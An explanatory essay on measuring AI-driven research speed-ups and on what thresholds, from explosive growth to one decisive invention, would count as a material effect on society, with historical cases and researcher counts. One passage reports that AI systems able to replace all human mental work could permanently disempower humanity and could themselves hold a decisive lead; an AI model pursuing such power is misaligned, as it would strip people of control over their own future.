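# How Much AI Would Have to Speed Up Research to Change Society

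## What a research speed-up is and how it is measured

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and help design the next system. People in the field usually state the effect as a factor, such as research going two, four or ten times as fast with AI as without it. How large must that factor be to affect people outside the laboratory, in the medicines they can get, the jobs they hold or the laws they live under? The answer depends a good deal on what the factor measures. An engineer can finish a program in a tenth of the usual time while the company's next model arrives only slightly sooner, and people call both changes "the speed-up from AI".

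The classic statement of the underlying idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, imagined a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything again. His argument does not specify how long each round of redesign takes or how much each round gains. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, extended the argument in 2001 and 2008 and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". The paper's nine economists accept the loop but argue that the explosion need not follow, because each improvement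 may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may have to wait for something that AI does not supply. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, add that writers now use Yudkowsky's term for any feedback from AI to better AI, for feedback so strong that growth keeps accelerating, and for AI that develops its successor alone. They dropped it as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is.

### Effort, progress and technology in one invented field

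A field's *research effort* is the amount of research that people or machines do in a period, counted in equivalent human researchers. A battery research field with 1,000 researchers, for example, has a research effort of 1,000. Its *level of technology* is what it can do at a given moment, such as store 100 units of energy per kilogram in its best battery. Its *rate of progress* is how fast that level rises, such as 5% a year.

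An *elasticity* is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose that adding ten researchers increases effort by 1% and raises the rate of progress from 5% to 5.03% a year. That is a 0.6% increase in the rate, so the elasticity of progress with respect to effort is 0.6. If the same elasticity holds for large changes, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by 2 to the power 0.6, or about 1.5, and the battery improves by about 7.6% a year. Ten times the effort gives about four times the rate.

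After ten years of 7.6% annual improvement, the battery stores 208 units, compared with 163 if the original 1,000 researchers had continued at 5%. Buyers care about this difference, which takes years to build up even though the research effort changed on the first day. The rate may also depend on the level already reached. Once the field has found the easy improvements, the same 1,000 people may improve the battery by less than 5% a year.

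### Four quantities that share a name

A *task speed-up* is how many times faster somebody finishes a task with AI than without it. A February study by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. But they cover only tasks on which people used the assistant, and people pick those tasks partly because the assistant is good at them.

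They also take on work that they would otherwise have skipped. In a separate survey, METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed.

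*Equivalent extra researchers* are a different measure, and it has two versions, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes with a thought experiment. The *serial* acceleration is the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings. The *parallel* acceleration is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but becoming X times as large, with new staff as skilled and well informed as the old. Redwood Research holds that a given parallel factor is worth much less than the same serial one. For example, if Tuesday's battery test depends on Monday's result, one researcher working four times as fast can do both on Monday, but four researchers at normal speed cannot. In practice, people may not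 keep the two apart. METR asked its respondents how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and also how many months they would have needed alone. It expected larger answers to the question about copies, because splitting work among people is inefficient, but did not clearly find them.

*Counts of output*, such as lines of code or published papers, are the easiest measures to collect and probably the hardest to interpret. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what such a figure might imply, though he gives this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of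 code is worth as much as it used to be. Under a standard economic model, each researcher then gets about 2.8 times as much done (8 to the power 0.5). Research also depends on computing power, and accounting for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the overall speed-up to about 1.8 times.

Anthropic's eightfold increase is itself uncertain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the gain per researcher to around two.

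The measure closest to what the opening question needs is the *progress multiplier*, the number of years of progress, at a stated earlier rate, that a field makes in one calendar year. In the battery field, doubled effort gave a multiplier of about 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use a similar measure for AI software. If one week of work with AI achieves what N weeks without it would, the multiplier is N. They compare against an imagined project that has no recent AI, and they hold computing power for training fixed on both sides. A comparison with the historical rate can give a quite different result. AI may contribute a great deal and only just keep progress at its old pace if improvements get harder to find. Progress may also exceed the old pace without any help from AI if a company buys more chips.

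### Faster than when, at what, and for how long

A speed-up factor is hard to use without a baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had found that several measures of AI ability were already rising faster after 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The choice of starting date can therefore change the result a lot. If a rate doubles twice, the speed-up is a factor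 of four when measured from before the first doubling, but a factor of two when measured from after it.

The choice of measure matters as much as the date. Anthropic employees estimated the gain in their own work at about 12 times, while the company's benchmark index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

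A speed-up factor is also specific to a field. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as mathematics and programming. The speed-up could vary widely even within AI development. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) considers software, chip design and chip production separately once AI takes over the work of improving AI. For software, it cites estimates of 2 to 20 times the earlier pace and calls them very speculative. For hardware, it reports chip designers' guesses that an AI designer working at 100 times human speed might make hardware improve two to four times as fast. Chip production would gain least at first, because a new factory takes years to build.

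The amount of progress a multiplier adds also depends on how long it lasts. A multiplier of ten that lasts one month yields nine extra months of progress, while a multiplier of 1.5 that lasts ten years yields five extra years.

In a forecasting exercise, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period in which *effective compute* grows by at least the same factor as it did over six earlier years. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system, multiplied by *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The definition is fully specified because it fixes a quantity, a baseline and a duration, but some forecasters still seem to have read it in other ways.

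### When only part of the work gets faster

Most claims about AI concern one part of research, usually the coding. What this does for the whole follows from simple arithmetic. Count the time a project takes without AI as 1. A share p of that time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, and the remaining 1 − p goes on everything else. With AI, the faster work takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

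1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in the 1960s about computers with many processors.

Suppose a battery project lasts fifty weeks. Forty go on reading, design, programming and analysis, and ten on waiting while test cells charge and discharge, so p, the share of the time that AI can shorten, is 80%. If AI does the forty weeks' work ten times faster, that work takes four weeks and the project takes fourteen, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did that work instantly, the ten weeks of testing would remain, so the project could run at most five times as fast. The testing is a *bottleneck*, a necessary input that limits the whole project because it does not speed up with the rest.

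| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall, if that share runs 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI already speeds up its part of the work a lot, the share of the work it speeds up matters much more than any further gain in speed. Going from ten to a hundred times faster on 80% of the work raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while raising the share from 80% to 95% at ten times faster nearly doubles the original 3.6. Time spent checking the AI's output reduces the overall speed-up. In the battery project, two weeks of checking would cut it from 3.6 to about 3.1.

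Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. If simulation takes almost no time, the battery team may simulate fifty designs and build only the best two, which would reduce the slow testing. Kwa's model allows for this through the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily one kind of work can replace another. At a value of zero, no substitution is possible and his formula becomes Amdahl's law. At a value of one, the speed-up has no upper limit. Doing 80% of the work ten times as fast then speeds up the whole project by a factor of 10 to the power 0.8, or about 6.3, which exceeds the maximum of five under Amdahl's law.

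Kwa thinks the Anthropic data rule out the strict version for coding. With half of research time spent on code and no substitution, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. This inference depends on lines of code being a good measure of output. If three-quarters of the new lines were padding or toys, useful output would only have doubled, and the strict version could still hold. Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for much more than a factor of two, which seems right, but he has no direct measure of how much of the new code is useful. It is probably safest to treat Amdahl's law as a low estimate where people are free to reorganise their work, and as close to exact where they are not, for example when a test takes ten weeks.

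The same reasoning appears in forecasts of far more capable systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined an AI that makes the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster. They estimated that software progress as a whole would be five times faster, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. They describe such estimates as largely intuitive and have since replaced the model.

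### A jump, a higher rate and a rising rate

One year of data is not enough to tell whether a research speed-up is a *one-off jump*, a *sustained higher rate* or a *rising rate*. In the battery field, with its 1,000 researchers and usual progress of 5% a year, AI might bring three years' worth of progress in the first year. If it did so by clearing a backlog, such as by searching old test results that nobody had had time to read, progress would then fall back to 5% a year, and the decade would bring twelve years' worth of progress instead of ten. If the multiplier stayed at three, the decade would bring thirty years' worth. If the multiplier rose by one each year, from three in the first year to twelve in the tenth, the decade would bring seventy-five years' worth.

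Without AI, the battery would have reached 163 units. It reaches 180 with the jump, 432 with the sustained rate and almost 3,900 with the rising rate. Physical limits would stop a real battery before it got that far. Forethought's picture of AI progress also ends in a plateau, which follows an initial speed-up when AI takes over from human researchers, a possible acceleration after that, and a peak rate.

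A rise can also stop well short of physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of AI development until another component limits overall progress, or until the first has little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, better code can at most double the chip's useful output. While it lasts, a growth spurt may look just like *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Self-sustaining acceleration requires feedback above a certain strength.

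### From AI research to society

The speed-ups that AI companies quote are for *AI research*, the research and engineering that aims to make AI systems more capable or efficient. To change society, faster AI research has to produce more capable AI, which has to speed up research in other fields. That research then has to improve technology, and the technology has to reach people in large enough amounts to change how they live.

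Speeding up an AI company's employees speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research considers a case where AI has the same effect as making every employee four times as fast. Experiments need computing power as well as people, so Redwood Research raises the four to the power 0.55 and gets AI research that runs about 2.15 times as fast. It attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster employees do not enlarge, so AI progress as a whole is about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speed-up in AI progress anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1.

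Whether faster AI research speeds up other research depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve AI itself, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities do best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and much of mathematics. An AI system could rapidly get better at tuning its own training software but improve little at judging which battery chemistry deserves a five-year programme. That would speed up AI research but not battery research. Narrow progress could still help other fields, for example if the system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Even then, battery researchers would need test cells and laboratories, and a manufacturer would have to build a factory and find customers.

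Elasticities multiply along a chain, so modest losses at each link compound. For illustration, if each of the four links has an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold speed-up at the start becomes a speed-up of about 2.6 times at the end. If each has an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes 1.15 times. Each link also takes time. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

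AI can also affect society without first speeding up other sciences, when people use it directly in offices, schools or armies. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI directly raises economic output, and the higher revenue pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further.

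## What would count as a material effect on society

No natural threshold determines when AI research has had a material effect on society. A new antibiotic, a fall in office jobs and a shift of power between states would all affect society, and they could result from very different speed-ups in research. Writers on AI have proposed at least six thresholds. Some require progress to be about ten times as fast as it is now, while others could be met without any general speed-up.

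### Explosive growth and transformative AI

The easiest criterion to measure comes from economics. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines *explosive growth* as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy, compared with about 3% now. His shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) describes the same change as the world economy doubling every two to three years instead of every twenty to thirty. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a slightly lower threshold of 20–30% a year.

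Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter definition that requires output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output recovered to 80 the next year, that 33% growth would not count, because 80 is below 130.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson described explosive growth as all the technological change since 1970 happening in five years. This description is helpful, but it equates tenfold growth in output with tenfold progress in technology, and output also grows when there are more workers and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where technology does not improve. If an AI system could do an average American worker's job and cost about $15,000 to build and power, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add such systems fast enough to grow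 by 30% a year. The $15,000 figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Still, the example shows that once research has produced AI that can replace most workers, explosive growth need not involve faster research.

AI's abilities could also grow explosively while measured output grew little, or grew only after a long delay, according to a later Open Philanthropy report on how suddenly AI might become able to do all human mental work.

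Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Because this leaves so much to judgement, he adds a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI qualifies if it can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016. Finally, it qualifies if it is itself the driving technology, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

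Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers tend to underestimate how large a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would be. He plotted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war and the share of people living in democracies. He chose these partly because few other measures go back far enough. On these measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. This sets a very high but imprecise bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean.

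Karnofsky gives no speed-up factor, and the history supports at least two. In the figures Davidson uses, growth in world output passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, a tenfold rise. Productivity growth, which is a closer measure of technological progress, rose much less. Economic historians estimate that English productivity grew by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860, which is 2.5 times as fast. "Another Industrial Revolution" could therefore mean a factor of ten over five centuries or a factor of 2.5 over a couple of generations.

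### The twentieth century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, define their criterion as a rate of technological progress. In a *century in a decade*, the world makes as much progress in ten years as it would in a hundred at roughly the past century's rate, so the progress multiplier must average ten over the decade. They count scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances as technological progress, as well as machines, and they think advanced AI is likely to bring about such a decade. The criterion does not specify how much research effort this would take.

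This criterion is close but not identical to explosive growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, which multiplies it roughly sevenfold in a century. A sevenfold rise in ten years is about 22% a year. If population growth added another 1%, total output would grow by about 23% a year, which would meet Cotra's version of the economic criterion but not Davidson's. The calculation assumes that the delay between a discovery and its effect on incomes shrinks in proportion as research speeds up.

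To show what such a decade might feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years starting in 1925. Each event comes a tenth as long after the start of 1925 as it really did. The moon landing of July 1969, for example, came 44.5 years after the start, so it moves to the middle of 1929.

| Event | Date or duration in the compressed century |
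|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | Late 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | Mid-1926 |
| Start of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb | October 1926 |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | About three months later |
| Second World War | About seven months from start to finish |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | Late 1928, lasting 31 hours |
| First footprints on the moon | Mid-1929 |

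Political events would speed up just as much. Thirty newly independent states would write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all be founded in less than eight months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

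If everything ran ten times as fast, including thought and conversation, nobody would notice and history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, and their argument depends on some processes not speeding up. People cannot think, learn or negotiate much faster than they do now, and many institutions meet on fixed schedules. Their second version of the thought experiment therefore has the technology of 1925–2025 arrive on its real dates, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Research fields would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to gain most, because researchers in those fields can get far by reasoning and simulation, and particle physics and drug development to gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

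The second version is probably the better guide. Faster research alone would not have shortened the missile crisis to 31 hours or left a president twenty minutes to think, because the pace of the crisis depended on ships, messages and the time two governments needed to decide. Faster research would instead have created a less dramatic but real danger, that the next weapon, and perhaps the next crisis, would arrive before anyone had absorbed the last one.

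### Slow decisions, a lead in power and single inventions

The uneven version suggests that an effect is material when change comes faster than institutions can decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no number for this, but their reasoning implies a threshold for each institution. Suppose a new technology normally leaves W years between the first warning signs and harm that is hard to undo, and an institution needs D years to respond. A progress multiplier of m shortens W to W/m but leaves D unchanged, so the institution is too slow once m exceeds W/D. For example, a parliament that takes four years to pass and enforce a law can deal with a technology that takes twelve years to spread. If such technologies spread three times as fast, the parliament has no time to spare, and at four times it is a year late.

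By the same reasoning, Robert Kennedy's remark corresponds to a factor of about thirteen, since the real crisis lasted thirteen days and he imagined a single day. Many laws have far less slack, and a factor of two could make them late. But institutions can also use AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help a lot, though they expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting good decisions.

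A different worry is that one company or state could get far enough ahead to overpower all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. This risk depends on the leader's speed relative to its rivals. If every state's military research ran ten times as fast from the same day, no new gap would open. If one state reached a multiplier of ten and its rival followed exactly a year later, the rival would stay nine years behind, measured at the old rate. Even if the leader only reached a multiplier of three, it would be ten years ahead after five years if its rivals stayed at one.

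Whether a ten-year technological lead is enough to rule the world depends on what advances it includes. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union and did not come to dominate it. A lead in research also gives little power until somebody builds the weapons. The leader could be AI systems themselves rather than a state or a company. According to the Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI development, it is very likely that AI systems able to replace all human mental work could also permanently disempower humanity if they aimed to.

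The last criterion is *one decisive invention*, good or bad. Karnofsky counts AI as transformative even if it speeds up only one highly important area of science, as long as the result drives a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A weaker and perhaps more natural version would count an invention that decides a war, ends an epidemic or makes a new kind of mass killing possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens, swarms of drones and nanotechnology among the candidates for harm. Such inventions don't require a general speed-up in research. If one of a thousand equally large fields ran a hundred times as fast and the rest didn't change, the average speed-up would be only about 1.1, but the effect on society could still be material if that field were virus design.

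### Three historical cases

All six criteria describe a possible future, but applying them to past episodes can show which would have met them. The verdicts below are matters of judgement, especially those marked "in part".

| Criterion | Industrial Revolution | American wartime research, 1940–45 | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | No | No | No |
| Transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Yes, by definition | No | No |
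| Century in a decade | No | No | No |
| Faster than institutions can decide | Doubtful | In part | In part |
| Lead that overpowers others | In part | In part | No |
| One decisive invention | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, in the weaker sense |

The Industrial Revolution was slow. British income per person grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1870, so it slightly more than doubled in 170 years. For much of that time the fast-changing industries, such as cotton and iron, were too small to move the national figures. The biggest change was in the kind of work people did, as workers moved from farms to industry. No single invention accounts for this, and the steam engine made little difference to productivity across the economy until after 1830. Industrial states gained the means to overpower many others, though none could overpower all the rest.

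It is less clear whether change came too fast for institutions to respond. Britain passed its first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, some sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills opened. But a delay that long probably had more to do with who held power than with a lack of time. If so, society can fail to respond in time even when growth is slow, and the speed-up is not the main cause of the failure.

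American research in the Second World War, described in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021), is almost the reverse case, a short and intense effort on a few problems. After France fell in June 1940, a group of scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian researchers to work on military technology. Their organisation, which became the Office of Scientific Research and Development, spent $6.2 million in its first financial year and $167.5 million in the year to June 1945, about 27 times as much. Within five years it had helped bring into use radar, mass-produced penicillin, new malaria treatments and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target. It also started the work on atomic fission that the army took over as the Manhattan Project.

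A 27-fold rise in spending does not mean that research ran 27 times as fast, because the organisation started from almost nothing and much of its money and staff would otherwise have gone to other science. James Conant, one of its leaders, wrote that advances in pure science mostly stopped during the war. The scientists were largely turning existing knowledge into equipment, and some of that knowledge came from Britain, as did the central device in American radar. This looks more like a one-off jump in a few fields, achieved partly by drawing money and staff from others, than a higher rate of progress across science. The effort easily meets the criterion of a decisive invention with the atomic bomb, and perhaps with penicillin. It also gave the United States a temporary lead in power. But both world wars rank far below the Industrial Revolution on Muehlhauser's measures, and the world economy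 did not come near 30% growth, which by Davidson's account it has never done.

The wartime effort is also evidence that institutions can speed up. Roosevelt created the new research committee thirteen days after the scientists came to see him. Contractors usually started work on the strength of a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. But no arrangement for international control of atomic weapons existed when the first bombs fell.

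The COVID-19 vaccines show how much speeding up one product can do. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often given as the previous record, took about four years, or roughly four times as long. The faster development built on many years of earlier research. Companies also ran stages of testing side by side and prepared factories before they had results, much as the Manhattan Project built several kinds of uranium plant before anyone knew which would work. The vaccines are estimated to have prevented millions of deaths in their first year. Medicine as a whole did not speed up fourfold, and the effect on society was much smaller than that of the industrial revolution.

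Even here, waiting for an institution to meet used up some of the time gained. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least fifteen days' notice of such meetings.

A test that required explosive growth or a century of progress in a decade would have missed all three cases. This does not prove that a tenfold speed-up is too high a threshold, because all three are famous for their effects, and many fields have probably sped up by a factor of two or four for a few years without anyone outside them noticing. Still, the cases show that a smaller speed-up can matter a great deal, either because a modest rise in the rate of progress lasts for generations or because a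 large rise occurs in work on the right problem.

### Would a doubling count?

If technology progressed twice as fast for ten years, the world would have in 2036 what it would otherwise have had in 2046. A patient whose cure was ten years away would wait five, if the doubling applied to the relevant branch of medicine. If income per person also grew at 4% a year instead of 2%, people would be about 21% richer after ten years than they would otherwise have been, and about 79% richer after thirty.

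Doubling the speed of progress would not satisfy the more demanding criteria. A century of progress would still take fifty years, and Davidson includes even 4% annual growth in his "standard story", in which growth stays broadly as it is. However, a doubling is nearly as large as the rise in English productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution. It could plausibly have a similar effect if it lasted as long, which was at least fifty years.

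For living standards, how long a speed-up in growth lasts often matters more than how large it is. Suppose a world economy starts at 100 and normally grows by 3% a year, reaching 181 after twenty years. If it grew by 30% in the first year and then returned to 3%, it would reach 228 instead. If it grew by 6% a year for all twenty years, it would reach 321. The steady 6% growth would leave people much better off, even though only the year of 30% growth meets Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

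For decisions and power, the size of the speed-up matters more. Speeding up research tenfold for one year and doubling its speed for nine years both add nine years of progress. A parliament that needs four years to respond could not do so before the one-year speed-up ended, but it could respond twice during the nine-year one. A rival that starts a year behind would fall nine more years behind in the first case and only one more in the second. A short burst can therefore do lasting damage while adding little to average incomes, especially if it produces a weapon that nobody can uninvent.

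### A low bar or a high one

Karnofsky sets a high bar for a practical reason. Someone choosing among causes should ask whether a development could compare with the most significant ones in history, and because the answer is usually no, the question rules out most candidates. A lower bar would admit cars, antibiotics, television and the internet, which all had a material effect on society while income per person in the leading economies kept growing at around 2% a year, as it has throughout the past 150 years. If a speed-up only has to produce changes of that size, ordinary progress already meets the criterion, which then cannot distinguish AI from earlier technologies.

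Another reason to set a high threshold is that a tenfold rise would be much harder to dispute than a doubling. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's recent speed-up in improving its models is 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values well above and below a doubling. With evidence this imprecise, people could argue for years over whether the world had crossed a low threshold.

But a high threshold can exclude effects that almost anybody would call material. The Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI development uses, as an early milestone, AI that could readily take over 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their value. The report estimates that this could add around $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion. Spread over ten years, the gain would raise annual growth from 3% to about 4%. That again falls within Davidson's standard story, but the people who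 now earn their living from those tasks would consider the effect material.

A high bar also delays the warning that society is changing. By the time statisticians had recorded a year of 30% growth, governments would already have had to make many of the important decisions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities to act well end early. The delay matters most to people who must prepare in advance, including AI companies that write speed-up thresholds into their safety policies. A threshold for preparing can reasonably be lower than one for declaring that society has changed, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

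The low bar seems closer to what most people outside the laboratory would mean by being materially affected. A doubling across many fields that lasted a decade or two would change which illnesses doctors could cure and what kinds of work people did, but a doubling confined to AI research for a single year might change neither. Any such threshold also has to be paired with the criterion of one decisive invention, since a new pathogen could kill millions in a year when average progress was normal.

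## How much research humanity does, and when AI would match it

Doubling the pace of progress across many fields would take a great deal of extra research, because people already do so much of it. The world has about ten million researchers, according to official counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably do as much research as all of them within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Their forecast depends on how many human researchers they count AI systems as equal to and how fast they expect AI research to grow, and both are less certain than the number of human researchers.

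### Ten million researchers, more or less

UNESCO compiles the official counts of researchers from national surveys. According to Our World in Data, these counts include professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, and students doing research for a master's degree or doctorate. The unit is the full-time equivalent, so two people who each spend half their working hours on research count as one.

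UNESCO counted 7.8 million such researchers in 2013 and, according to the research policy news service Science|Business, 8.8 million in 2018. Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*, which repeats United Nations figures, gives 1,352 researchers per million people for 2021, or about 10.7 million in a world of 7.9 billion.

Most of these figures come from employers, who may not report an engineer who does research one day a week. *How many researchers are there in the world?* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) therefore uses an American survey that asks college graduates what they do at work. It counts a full-time employee as one researcher if research is their main activity, and as a quarter of one if it is a secondary activity. This gives 5.65 million full-time equivalents in the United States, 2.6 times UNESCO's figure, which extrapolates from a baseline about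 twenty years old. The paper then scales up the numbers for other countries in a similar way.

| Who counts | World total (millions) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, full-time equivalent | 7.8 | 2013 |
| Researchers, full-time equivalent | 8.8 | 2018 |
| Researchers, full-time equivalent | about 10.7 | 2021 |
| Researchers plus technicians, managers and clerical staff, full-time equivalent | 14.3 | 2014–18 |
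| The same, scaled up from the American survey | 23.2 | 2014–18 |
| People whose main work is research and development | 35.0 | 2014–18 |
| The same, plus people who do it as a secondary activity | 97 | 2014–18 |

The largest figure, 97 million people, is the least useful for a comparison with AI. Nearly two-thirds of them do research only as a secondary activity, and the estimate assumes that graduates outside the United States divide their time much as American graduates do. Even this figure omits researchers without a degree, whom the survey did not cover.

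Spending and paper counts are rougher measures of research. *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024* (2025), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, estimates that the world spent $2.87 trillion on research and development in 2024, about 2% of its output. That is roughly $250,000 per researcher, but the money also pays for technicians, buildings and equipment. When a country has no recent data, WIPO assumes that it still spends the same share of its output on research as before, so part of the total reflects estimates of economic growth.

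WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) reports a record two million scientific articles in 2024, or about one for every five researchers. This count omits discoveries that companies don't publish, which is a large gap because businesses finance more than three-quarters of research in the United States and China.

Research effort grows slowly by any of these measures. The number of researchers rose by about 3.3% a year between 2014 and 2018, and by about 4% a year between 2015 and 2021. Research spending grew by 5.1% a year from 2015 to 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025), but its growth slowed to 2.9% in 2024, according to WIPO. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4%, close to the average of 4.3% that economists estimated for 1930–2015. At 4% a year, research effort doubles in about eighteen years. It cannot grow that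 fast forever, because the world's population grows by only about 1% a year and population growth is slowing.

### How to count AI systems as researchers

*Parity* is the point at which AI adds as much research effort as all human researchers together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI's effort by the number of extra human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to replace it. At parity, adding AI is therefore equivalent to doubling the number of human researchers. Because the extra researchers work remotely, the measure covers only work that people can do at a computer, not physical work such as handling test tubes or building prototypes.

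One way to make the conversion is to multiply the number of copies of an AI system by several factors:

equivalent researchers = copies × speed × hours × quality × (1 − share lost to extra duplication)

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person. The copies work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a researcher who works 40. Before any adjustments, they equal 100,000 × 10 × 4.2, or 4.2 million researchers, about 40% of the human total. If each hour of their work is worth half an hour of a human researcher's, the figure falls to 2.1 million. If a third of that work also repeats what other copies have done, it falls to 1.4 million, or 13% of the human total.

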